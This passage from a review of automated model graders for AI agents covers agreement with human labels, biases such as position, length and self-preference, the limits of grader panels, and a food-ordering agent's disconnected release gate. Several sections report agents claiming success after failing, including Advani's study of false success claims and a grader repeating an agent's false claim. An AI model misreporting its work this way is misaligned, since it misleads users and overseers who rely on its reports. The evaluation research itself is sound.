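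*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a simulated iPhone for a fictional user. An instruction such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out details, and the agent has to infer some from the user's history and ask about the rest. The grader, Claude Sonnet 5, is given every action and screenshot. It also gets the user's profile and the intended answers, such as a party of three at 7:30, which the agent can't see. Its prompt tells it to apply each criterion literally, even if the user's goal seems to require more.

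On 100 runs, this grader agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) and on 97.0% of verdicts on whether the whole task succeeded (kappa 0.94). Ning and colleagues also used Gemini 3.7 Flash to regrade all the runs from their main experiment, and the two graders agreed on 95.9% of criteria.

The tasks in *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) are longer and messier. In one, the agent analyses the supply risk for nickel, using government statistics and company reports that cover different years, and writes eight files. GPT-5.5 grades both the transcript and the finished files. Li and colleagues had it twice grade Claude Opus 4.8's runs on 50 tasks, and compared each set of verdicts with human verdicts on 941 decisions. The grader disagreed with the human verdicts on 3.6% of decisions the first time and 3.4% the second, with a kappa of about 0.90 both times. Its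 two sets of verdicts differed from each other on 3.3% of decisions.

The remaining errors may not all be random. If each grading varied randomly around a stable verdict, and the person always gave that verdict, the person would differ from each grading about half as often as the two gradings differ from each other, or 1.7% of the time. The observed rate is twice that. The excess could come from consistent mistakes by the grader or from slips by the person, but each comparison contains only 30-odd disagreements, too few to tell.

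A second model grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed far fewer of the same runs. Li and colleagues count a task as complete only if the run meets every completion criterion. By that standard, Opus 4.8 with the relevant skill to follow completed 54% of the 50 tasks according to the human verdicts, and 52% and 56% according to GPT-5.5's two gradings. Sonnet 5.5's grading gave 30%, so its verdicts must have differed from the human ones on at least 12 of the 50 runs. The average share of criteria met fell only from 82% to 78%, but one extra failed criterion is enough to fail a run.

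GPT-5.5 had also drafted the rubrics, which two experts then revised, so the wording may suit it better than other models. Another possible reason is that some criteria need interpretation. One requires that the agent "routes sources by reliability and scope" before using them, and two careful readers could easily differ on whether it did. The two graders in iPrefBench mostly checked definite answers, such as a restaurant and a time.

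### Low agreement

The weaker results come from studies in which graders give a single verdict on a whole run. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 runs in which agents used websites to shop, post on forums or update records in office software. Six experts on web agents labelled whether each run succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether the agent got stuck repeating actions. The paper then compared the verdicts of 12 graders with these labels. The most precise grader, based on GPT-4o, passed 83% of the successful runs, but 30% of the runs it passed had failed.

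Many of the graders' mistakes came from accepting the agent's own account of its work. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened a different product but wrote that it had found the right one, and a grader that could not see the page accepted this. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then declared success, and the grader repeated the claim in its reasoning.

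The same grader also did better on some benchmarks than on others. On WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in office software, 95% of GPT-4o's passes were correct, but on WorkArena++, which has longer tasks on the same platform, only 63% were. Some of that drop may be because agents seldom succeed on the longer tasks. When good runs are rare, a larger share of passes will be wrong even if the grader is no worse.

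The benchmarks' official rules, which are applied by code, did not match the experts well either. They were right about 84% of the runs they passed, but they rejected 44% of the runs the experts judged successful. For instance, one rule rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the name. On one benchmark, WebArena, the experts judged that an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded on 55% of tasks. The rate was 64% according to the GPT-4o grader and 31% according to the rules.

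Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested much newer graders than the 2025 ones on 292 of the same runs, of which 92 had succeeded and 200 had failed. Each grader gave a probability that the run had succeeded, and a run passed at 0.5 or above. The table restates the results as the share of failed and successful runs that each grader flagged. The last column, AUROC, is the chance that a grader gives a random successful run a higher probability than a random failed one, so it does not depend on the cut-off.

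| Grader | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Agreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 65% | 78% | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 92% | 37% | 83% | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93% | 35% | 84% | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% | 46% | 84% | 0.933 |
| Kev-4B | 79% | 12% | 82% | 0.887 |

The four large models make the opposite mistake to their predecessors and reject too many good runs, between a third and two-thirds of them. They pass few bad runs (Opus 5.5 passed 6 of the 200), and between 77% and 89% of their passes are correct.

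Much of this comes from the 0.5 cut-off. Opus 5.5 is the best of the five at ranking good runs above bad ones, but it flags almost half of the good runs because it gives them a probability below 0.5. Kev-4B, a small decision model, is worse at ranking but has a higher Youden index at this cut-off, 0.67 against 0.51 for Opus 5.5. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's cut-off until its passes were as reliable as those of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B passed only 29% of the good runs, compared with 65% for GPT-5.6. A team that asks its grader for a probability should use its own labelled runs to choose the cut-off rather than default to 0.5.

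Moving the cut-off may not make the verdicts on side effects reliable. The four large models had F1 scores of only 27–34% on side effects, compared with 84–90% on whether the agent had repeated itself pointlessly. Only 19 runs had side effects, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the smaller decision models did no better. For the shop, a side effect might be a second refund or a change to another customer's address, and an open question such as "did the agent do anything it shouldn't have?" is a poor way to look for either.

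Results for phone agents are similar. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gathered 931 runs on Android apps, 53% of them successful. Two to four graduate students labelled each run and discussed any disagreements. Wang and colleagues then tested six grading methods with each of five models, all from 2025. The 30 combinations misjudged between 9% and 24% of runs. The most accurate was Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and 48 screenshots from the run. One of the more elaborate methods used about six times as many tokens and was no more accurate.

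The direction of the errors depended on the grader model here too. Wang and colleagues closely examined the failures of two models and found that one tended to reject good runs while the other tended to accept bad ones. Training on one kind of agent also did not carry over to another. A grader that other researchers had fine-tuned on web runs was less accurate on phone runs than all 30 combinations.

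The next table shows these results alongside those of Ma and colleagues, whose graders judged whole runs of agents that work with images and tools.

| Study | Grader | Verdict on | Human labels | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | One criterion | 747 verdicts, 60 tasks | 98.5% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | One criterion | 941 verdicts, 50 tasks | 96% |
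| Ning and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | One criterion | 100 runs | 95.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Five models, six methods | Whole run | 931 runs | 76–91% |
| Ma and colleagues | Four models | Whole run | 100 runs | 80–87% |
| Subramanian | Four large models, with the 0.5 cut-off | Whole run | 292 runs | 78–84% |

Averaging several measures can hide even larger gaps between people and model graders, such as the one on irreversible actions in Singh and colleagues' telecom calls.

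### Human disagreement and the mix of runs

Part of the gap comes from the labels, because people do not fully agree on whole runs. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 88.4% of Wang and colleagues' runs, and on 89.3% of the runs that Lù and colleagues had two people label. Ma and colleagues' experts agreed about as often. A grader could hardly reach 98% agreement with labels this inconsistent.

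Graders could still agree more closely with the human labels. If two annotators who agree 88.4% of the time each differ from the final verdict independently and equally often, each would match it on about 94% of runs, compared with 90.9% for Wang and colleagues' best grader and 76.4% for the worst. We can't make the same estimate for iPrefBench, where one person labelled each run, or for SkillForgeBench, which has a single set of human verdicts. People may agree more closely on narrow criteria than on whole runs, but neither study shows that they do.

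The share of failures in each sample, which can inflate agreement, explains very little of the difference between the two studies. Vidgen and colleagues' experts failed 72% of criteria, and 68% of Subramanian's runs had failed. Chance agreement is about 59% both in Vidgen and colleagues' sample and for GPT-5.6 with reasoning in Subramanian's, but kappa is 0.96 for Vidgen and colleagues and 0.61 for Subramanian.

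Agreement depends heavily on the share of runs that failed, so these figures may not carry over to a team's own agent. Opus 5.5 agreed with the experts on 84% of runs in a sample where two-thirds had failed. If only 5% of the shop's runs were failures and the grader's error rates stayed the same, agreement would fall to 56%, because nearly all the runs would be successful ones, which the grader misjudges more often.

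### Evidence and grader models

The effect of evidence on a grader's accuracy is well established, because two of the studies changed the evidence and kept the grader the same. Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the agent's actions and reasoning, either alone or with a screenshot or text version of the final page. The grader passed 74% of the successful runs without the page, 78% with the screenshot and 86% with the text. The share of its passes that were correct rose much less, from 61% to at most 65%. Wang and colleagues found that four graders became 2 to 7 points more accurate when given 48 screenshots instead of only the last one.

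Graders did not always do better with more evidence. GPT-4o mini's passes were slightly less reliable when it was given both the screenshot and the page text than when it was given the screenshot alone. Two graders were 3 to 4 points less accurate with 192 tiny screenshots than with 48 larger ones that had the same total number of pixels.

These effects are too small to explain the whole gap between the high and low results, but the evidence available to graders differed between the studies by more than a few screenshots. Most tasks in APEX-Agents ask for a written reply, which the grader can read directly. In iPrefBench, the grader has the answer key. Subramanian's graders had to work out from text alone whether a series of clicks had achieved a goal, although 92 of the 292 runs came from a benchmark designed to require vision. The lack of screenshots may be why they doubted so many successes,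 but Subramanian did not repeat the test with screenshots.

Accuracy also depends on the grader model. Within any one method, Wang and colleagues' five models differed in accuracy by 6 to 10 points. Across all six methods, the choice of method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model 21%. But most of the method's share came from two weak methods. Without them, the choice of model explained 49% and the choice of method 11%.

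A team does not necessarily need the most powerful model available. Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, produced the best result in Wang and colleagues' study and the 98.5% in APEX-Agents, where it ran with little reasoning. In Subramanian's test, Opus 5.5 was the best at ranking runs, but at the 0.5 cut-off it agreed with the experts no more often than GPT-5.6 with reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 differed sharply on SkillForgeBench, although both are strong models and graded the same runs with the same rubrics.

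### Written criteria

The most obvious difference between the high and low results is that graders applied narrow criteria, written in advance, in the high ones and judged whether the run succeeded in the low ones. This difference probably matters. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, for example, graders agreed well with people on narrow questions about coding agents but poorly on broad ones. But none of the six studies in the table had one grader judge the same runs both with and without a written rubric, so the size of the effect is unknown.

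Wang and colleagues came closest to testing whether splitting a task into smaller checks helps, and their result is discouraging. In one of their methods, a model divides the task into sub-goals and then checks each one against the screenshots. Its accuracy was 78–84%, and for all five grader models it did worse than a simple prompt that asks for one verdict. The method also shows the grader the screenshots in a different way, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that splitting up a task is not enough if a model makes up the criteria as it grades.

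In the studies that found high agreement, people had worked on the criteria beforehand. Vidgen and colleagues' experts wrote the criteria and checked them against a model answer for each task. Li and colleagues' experts split compound criteria, removed superficial ones and gave vague ones explicit conditions for passing and failing. The kettle rubric, which specifies a fixed amount and ten business days, is more like these criteria than like a question about overall success.

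Graders can agree with people more or less often on whole runs than on individual criteria. Ning and colleagues' tasks have about five criteria each, so disagreement on 4.3% of them means about 20 wrong verdicts across the 100 runs. Only three runs got the wrong overall verdict. The agents failed most of the tasks, and an extra failed criterion doesn't change the result of a run that has already failed. An agent that usually succeeds has more good runs, and a single false alarm is enough to fail one of them. The shop should therefore measure agreement on the overall verdict as well as on each criterion, using runs from the agent it plans to release.

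### Developers who test their own graders

All three high results come from developers who checked the grader they had chosen for their own benchmark. Vidgen and colleagues, for instance, picked Gemini 3 Flash after several rounds of internal testing. Choosing a grader carefully is good practice, but the agreement rate then describes a grader and criteria that suit each other. A benchmark whose grader disagreed with people half the time would also be harder to publish, which would raise the published agreement rates.

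No study isolates this effect, and some evidence suggests that it isn't a full explanation. Lù and colleagues designed several of the graders in their comparison, yet reported that none of them was right about more than 70% of the runs it passed. Wang and colleagues also tested their own grader, the simple prompt, which came first with three of the five models and reached at most 90.9%. A fair test would need outsiders to label new runs from one of the high-agreement benchmarks and grade them with the developers' grader and rubric unchanged.

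## Which biases distort a grader's scores?

An agreement rate measures how often a grader differs from people, but it doesn't separate random errors from biases. A bias shifts scores in one direction because of something that should not count, such as the order of two answers or the confidence of an agent's last message. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human judgments, and described three biases: graders favoured answers in certain positions, longer answers and answers from their own model. The effects of position and length have shrunk in the newest graders, but the preference for a grader's own model remains.

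### Position

A grader that compares two replies may favour whichever comes first or second. A team can measure this by showing the grader each pair in both orders and counting how often the first reply wins. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this with 21 graders on MT-Bench. The first reply's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

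Looking up a grader in such a list isn't enough, because the bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points off in Norman and colleagues' test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it strongly favoured the second of two summaries. In 908 pairs, its choice changed with the order. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of them, and whichever came first for one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

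A changed verdict after a swap isn't proof of bias, since a grader may also change its verdict when it gets the identical prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtract one rate from the other:

*E* = (share of verdicts that change after the swap) − (share that change on a plain repeat).

If a grader changes 9% of its verdicts after a swap and 6% on a repeat, *E* is 3 points. Lukassen and colleagues call *E* a bias only when the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 5 points. In their October 2026 tests, all eight decision models changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, while the five language-model graders from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed theirs.

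Older open-weight models were far worse. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that four families of them reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the replies was swapped. Indecision alone could not produce that figure, because if a grader prefers reply X with probability *p* whatever the order, two independent gradings disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%.

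The standard remedy for position bias is to grade each pair of replies in both orders and record a tie if the grader's preferred reply changes. This cancels a preference for one slot but doubles the number of gradings. Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards any real preference the grader had on the pairs recorded as ties for this reason. A check that judges one reply against fixed criteria avoids position bias because there is no second reply.

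### Length

Norman and colleagues also tested whether graders prefer the longer of two answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 graders, but the researchers used only one grading prompt and warn against generalising from it.

A correlation across ordinary answers is also an indirect test, since longer answers differ in content too. Adding useless text to an answer tests the effect of length more directly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added a fixed, harmless passage, and its measure of length bias was 0.547 for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for models from the company MiniMax. Norman and colleagues found their lowest correlation, 0.0004, in a MiniMax model, so a near-zero correlation is weak evidence that padding has no effect.

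The only remedy these studies isolate is using a stronger grader. The shop can at least test its own grader by padding both good and bad replies. Lukassen and colleagues likewise pad either the better or the worse answer, because a grader may reward padding as thorough or penalise it as long-winded. A penalty for padding does harm only when the better answer is padded.

### BabelJudge: damaged answers with known labels

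*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests graders without human labels. It damages a good reference answer, so the intact answer is the right choice by construction. There are five kinds of damage: cutting off the end, reordering sentences, altering numbers, removing names, and padding the answer with repeated sentences. KC applied each at two strengths to ten reference answers in each of four languages and showed every pair in both orders, for 200 gradings per language. The only grader was a compressed 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

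| Language | Chose the intact answer | Same choice in both orders | Chose the padded answer | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% | 0.550 |

The last column combines the measures:

*R* = (0.6*a* + 0.4*c*) × (1 − 0.8|Δ|) × (1 − 0.7 max(0, 2*v* − 1)),

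where *a* is the share of intact answers chosen, *c* is the share of pairs with the same choice in both orders, Δ is the difference in the intact answer's win rate between the two orders, and *v* is the share of padded answers chosen. The weights are KC's own choice, as is the proposed minimum of 0.65 for using a grader. The penalty for padding starts only when *v* passes 50%, so it had no effect on these scores.

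The table does not support KC's claim that accuracy alone understates the grader's trouble with Swahili. From Hindi to Swahili, accuracy falls by 17.5 points and the reliability score by 16.4, though KC's text gives the second gap as 23 points. KC also concludes that order matters more than quality in Swahili, where the grader chose the same answer in both orders on only 48% of pairs. But the intact answer's win rate differed by only 8 points between the orders, so the reversals must have gone in both directions. This looks more like noise than a preference for one position.

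Ten answers per language is a very small sample. The padding figures come from 40 gradings each, so the English and Hindi figures represent only 3 and 10 gradings. Removing capitalised words, one of KC's ways to find names, also can't work the same way in Hindi and Arabic, whose scripts have no capitals. Still, weaker grading in Swahili would fit with four studies cited in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), in which graders gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. If the shop has Swahili-speaking customers, it should validate its grader on Swahili conversations.

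For agents, KC applies the same idea to whole runs, with nine kinds of damage:

- changing the value of an argument, leaving out a required one or adding a meaningless one
- swapping one tool for another, or inserting a call to a tool that does not exist
- dropping a step or altering a tool's result
- stopping the run halfway
- padding the run with repeated steps

The software then calculates how often the grader prefers the intact run, with separate figures for wrong arguments and invented calls, and how often it prefers the padded run. KC reports no results for any of these, so BabelJudge provides a way to test whether graders favour long runs or miss invented calls and wrong arguments, but no evidence that they do. The closest measurements are Mohammadi's, in which the step-checking grader caught every invented product and every wrong refund amount.

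A team that uses KC's method should check that each damaged run is worse than the original. Dropping a step usually breaks a run, but if the agent looked up the same order twice, removing one lookup improves the run.

### The grader's own model family

Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models favour their own writing, and linked this to their ability to recognise it. The effect is hard to measure because a model's answers may really be better. Awuni and colleagues found that comparing each grader's support for its own family with its support for other families was misleading, because the result correlated at 0.95 with how strong the families were. They got a usable measure by keeping the answers fixed and changing the grader. Answers then received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a grader of the same family than from graders from other families, and controlling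 for human preferences did not shrink the effect.

The same approach shows that current models clearly favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did, and all eight models favoured themselves. In conversations with simulated patients, the gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

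Hiding the authors' names evidently does not remove the family effect, and showing them reduced the gap by only 0.09 positions. A rubric did not remove the gap either. Familiarity seems to be part of the cause. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable each grader found the text, the family effect shrank by 61%. A grader may also share the beliefs behind an answer. For example, a model that is wrong about a dose can write the wrong dose and then mark it correct.

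Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested graders on yes/no criteria that code can verify, where taste should play no part. They divided the rate at which a grader wrongly passed its own failing outputs by the rate for unrelated models' failing outputs. On coding tasks, the ratio for GPT-5 was about 20, but this compares two small error rates, since GPT-5 got 97% of all its verdicts right. On instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were slightly above 1, and the difference was statistically significant for two of 12 graders.

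A grader can also be stricter with its own answers than with other models', as Llama 4 Maverick was on medical chats, where Pombal and colleagues used a panel's majority as the reference. But self-preference still shifted some models' overall scores by up to 10 points. It was much stronger when graders compared two answers than when they applied yes/no criteria. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found only modest leniency towards models from the grader's own family when it used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as graders.

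This bias matters most to the shop when it compares agents running on different companies' models. A grader from a third model family is the obvious choice there. If both versions of the agent run on the same model, the bias applies to both and distorts the comparison less, though it may still raise both scores above a fixed pass mark.

### Polished work

Graders can also score work too highly because it looks good. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes code that a grader scored 4 out of 5 and a person scored 2. It found that graders give too much credit for clear names, neat structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs.

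In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), graders checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second model checked suspicious positive scores for agent runs against the record and found 143 that the evidence did not support. Some had gone to agents stuck in a loop, and others to "pseudo-tool calls", which look like actions but never took place. The review covered only scores that met certain trigger rules, so the count gives little indication of how common such mistakes are.

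Tone can distort a grader's scores as much as neatness. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. A team that uses such a model to grade conversations with upset customers should test it for this bias.

Some graders are too strict. The four large models in Subramanian's test rejected between a third and two-thirds of the good web runs. A team therefore needs to measure whether its grader is too lenient or too strict before trying to correct it, because telling an overly strict grader to be sceptical would make it worse.

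### Confident claims of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines false success, in which an agent fails a task but claims to have completed it. The study covers 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench, where the database shows what really happened. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended with a false claim, such as that the refund had gone through. It admitted the failure in another 753, and the rest were unclear. False claims made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often argued in its written reasoning that an action must have worked, rather than checking.

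Advani then asked five graders whether the agent had completed the task, using a sample of false and true successes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best AUROC, 0.64 (0.5 is guessing), when it could not see the agent's closing message. Giving graders a checklist, an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, or even the full task specification with the expected actions did not produce a higher AUROC.

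The agent's wording partly explains the graders' errors. Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures as confident claims of success and left the rest of each run unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases. But wording can't explain all of the errors, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's. The graders were also poor at judging from the tool results whether the task was complete.

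Advani reports an even lower best score, 0.54, for coding agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, and concludes that graders mistake a long series of calls for success. But all 200 runs in that test had failed, half with a false claim of success and half with an admission of failure. A perfect grader would have marked every run "not completed" and scored 0.5, so the test can't show that graders miss failures. A bias towards long runs is plausible but hasn't been measured well.

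A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did much better on the customer-service runs, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. If people can review 10% of runs, it would find 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best grader, though half of its flags would be false alarms. It also depends on the vocabulary of its training domain. A classifier trained on airline conversations scored below 0.70 on retail ones, as did one trained on retail and tested on airline. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, one version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.

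Advani's graders date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Whichever grader it uses, the shop can more simply check the refunds table, which will have no row for a refund the agent claimed but never issued. For claims that can't be checked against a table, *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes revising the rubric's wording against a small set of runs with known outcomes, without changing the grader model.

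### Repeated gradings and reworded prompts

Norman and colleagues had 16 graders judge the same pairs three to five times at temperature 0. Average consistency was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench, where 1 means that the repeated verdicts always match. Earlier studies they cite found matching verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A low temperature therefore effectively reduces random variation, where the provider allows it.

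A repeatable grader can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 graders, at 0.992, and also had the largest position bias. A grader that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable as long as the answers stayed in the same order.

Rewording the prompt can have little effect on accuracy. Kohli changed the wording, reversed the order of the answer options and raised the temperature to 0.5, and the nine-model panel's accuracy stayed between 71.8% and 72.9%. Asking the models to reason first lowered it to 69.2%. These figures are for the whole panel, so changes in individual graders may have cancelled out. A team should reword its own grader's prompt, regrade its labelled runs, and make the criteria more detailed if the verdicts change.

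### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging more gradings reduces random error but not bias. Suppose each score equals the true quality plus *b* + *e*, where *b* is a constant bias and *e* is random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The average of *n* independent gradings has a standard error of σ/√*n*, but *b* is unchanged. If σ is 1 point on a five-point scale and *b* is 0.3, the standard error falls from 0.1 after 100 gradings to 0.01 after 10,000. The average then looks very precise but is still about 0.3 points too high.

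With pass/fail verdicts, a grader's random mistakes make two versions look closer than they are, but the better one still scores higher. If the grader also favours the weaker version because that version runs on the same model as the grader, the weaker version can score higher, and more runs will then make the team more confident in the wrong choice.

A panel of graders has the same limitation, because errors its members share do not average out. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/φ independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between its members' errors. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which would limit a panel to about 2.6 independent votes.

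Running one model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Qwen3 models, so three votes give about as much information as 1.03 independent votes. Repeated votes from MiniMax models were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71.

Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy than they look. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the nine agreed on an answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Using models from different companies did not fix this. The three most closely correlated pairs each came from two different companies, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 1.93. Weighting the models by accuracy or by estimated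 error rates closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel.

Better models may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2025 study of more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers.

Some panels beat their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it was more accurate than any single grader. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's study, the best single models matched or beat the panel, but finding the best model takes labelled data. A team that has validated its graders already has that data, so it can compare the panel with its best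 member on the same runs before paying for several graders.

A panel of graders can reduce a bias only if its members don't all share it. Graders from different model families tend to prefer their own family, so combining their votes partly cancels this preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five families reduced it without eliminating it. If every grader tends to accept poor work, a majority vote will accept it too. *Beyond Consensus* got better results by letting a minority of graders reject an answer, although the graders' poor detection of invalid feedback still limited its accuracy. A veto also lets through more of the individual graders' false alarms, so the shop would have to check how often it rejects good runs.

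## Which failures do graders overlook?

Bias can make a grader misjudge a fault that it could have judged correctly. A grader can also overlook a fault because the rubric has no criterion for it, the evidence spans several turns, or the grader lacks the subject knowledge to recognise the mistake. Sometimes the grader reports the fault, but the release gate does not use the report.

### A food-ordering agent and its gate

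*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) measured how many known problems an automated grader caught in a real product, the food-ordering agent whose model-free checks the same authors described in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*. The agent takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. It searches the menu, fills a cart and applies dietary restrictions, and it should place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. A program tests the agent with generated conversations of five to nine customer turns, drawn from 34 kinds of scenario.

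After each conversation, a grader marks three criteria as pass or fail: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It can also add a free-text note about a suspected bug. Failed criteria go into a ledger of cases for later regression tests. A separate gate determines whether the conversation passes.

Human reviewers read the conversations and tool calls, and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred. In one batch they found nine patterns, two of which the automated system had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the gate did not fail any conversation. A third review produced 147 suspected issues, and a verifier assigned to refute them confirmed 85. Several patterns in that batch were old faults that had returned after a fix, and the gate missed them again.

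The two captures that Zhang and colleagues credit to the gate almost certainly came from the ledger, which doesn't block anything. Their numbering puts the whole first batch (conversations 166 to 196) inside the second (166 to 265), where the gate failed nothing.

The counts are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 6% to 55% for two of nine and 0% to 14% for none of 23. All the data come from one product, one brand and one unnamed grader model. The product's own team supplied the labels, and the 23 defects depend on a single analyst's judgement. The test program also overrepresents scenarios such as cancellations and complicated diets, where the gate does worst, so the gate would probably catch a larger share of the problems in ordinary traffic.

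The human reviewers missed defects too. When two annotators separately labelled 80 conversations without seeing the grader's output, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. The team's reviews therefore probably undercount defects.

### A gate that ignored the grader

The gate fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, gives no reply or breaks a fixed assertion. A low score from the grader cannot make it fail, so the gate's score of zero is almost no evidence about the grader. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote a bug note on 125 and the gate passed every one. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121 conversations, always because the agent had not replied. It passed all 144 in which the agent replied and the grader wrote a note about quality.

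Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing criteria to the rubric and failing the gate if a conversation fails any of them or the grader notes a bug. They call this the easiest high-yield fix, since the grader already notes the right problem in most defective conversations. They have not tested it, and false alarms may be a problem. The grader wrote notes on 57% of conversations, but the two annotators found defects in only 19% and 11% of theirs. The samples may differ, and people miss defects, but a gap this wide suggests that many of the notes are false alarms. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword and did not compare each one with a human verdict, so the number of correct notes is unknown.

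A team in this position should first label a sample of the conversations that have notes and count how many contain the fault the note describes. If most of the notes are wrong, letting them block releases would stop nearly every version of the agent.

Checking that the gate is connected is much easier. The shop could tell its refund agent to promise every customer that their money will arrive tomorrow, run the usual tests, and see whether the gate blocks the build. A deliberate fault similar to the one in *LLM Readiness Harness* would have immediately shown that the food-ordering agent's gate was disconnected.

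### Faults without a criterion

Half of the recurring problems in the ordering agent had no matching criterion in the rubric:

| Kind of problem | Patterns found by reviewers | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State, such as cart contents and quantities | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Partly covered by intent |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Guardrails, such as confirmation and budget | 3 | None |
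| Recovery, such as returning from a handoff to staff | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergens | 2 | None |

Of the grader's 125 notes, 114 described a problem with confirmation or the cart, and the grader recorded the failure under brand voice in 113 of those conversations. In one scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm anyway. A safe agent would check the cart items against the allergy before ordering. The grader also recorded failures of this kind under brand voice. A developer who saw the low brand voice score would probably start by editing the agent's tone, although the fault was in how the agent handles orders.

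The natural fix is to add a criterion, and Mohammadi's experiment is the best evidence that this can work. A grader given the whole run missed most of the repeated lookups until its prompt included an instruction to check each step. Zhang and colleagues expect less from their own fix, predicting that new criteria would give confirmation failures the right label but catch few of the faults that span several turns. They suggest testing this by adding the four missing criteria and regrading a batch that people have already labelled.

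A team also needs a way to find missing criteria. *State-Grounded Conditioning* (2026) describes a grader for whole customer sessions that can flag an item for insufficient evidence or a suspected mismatch with the rubric. The team resolves these flags before code calculates the scores. The paper does not measure whether this helps, but the method is easy to copy. The shop could add an "other fault" field to its refund rubric and have someone read the grader's entries each week.

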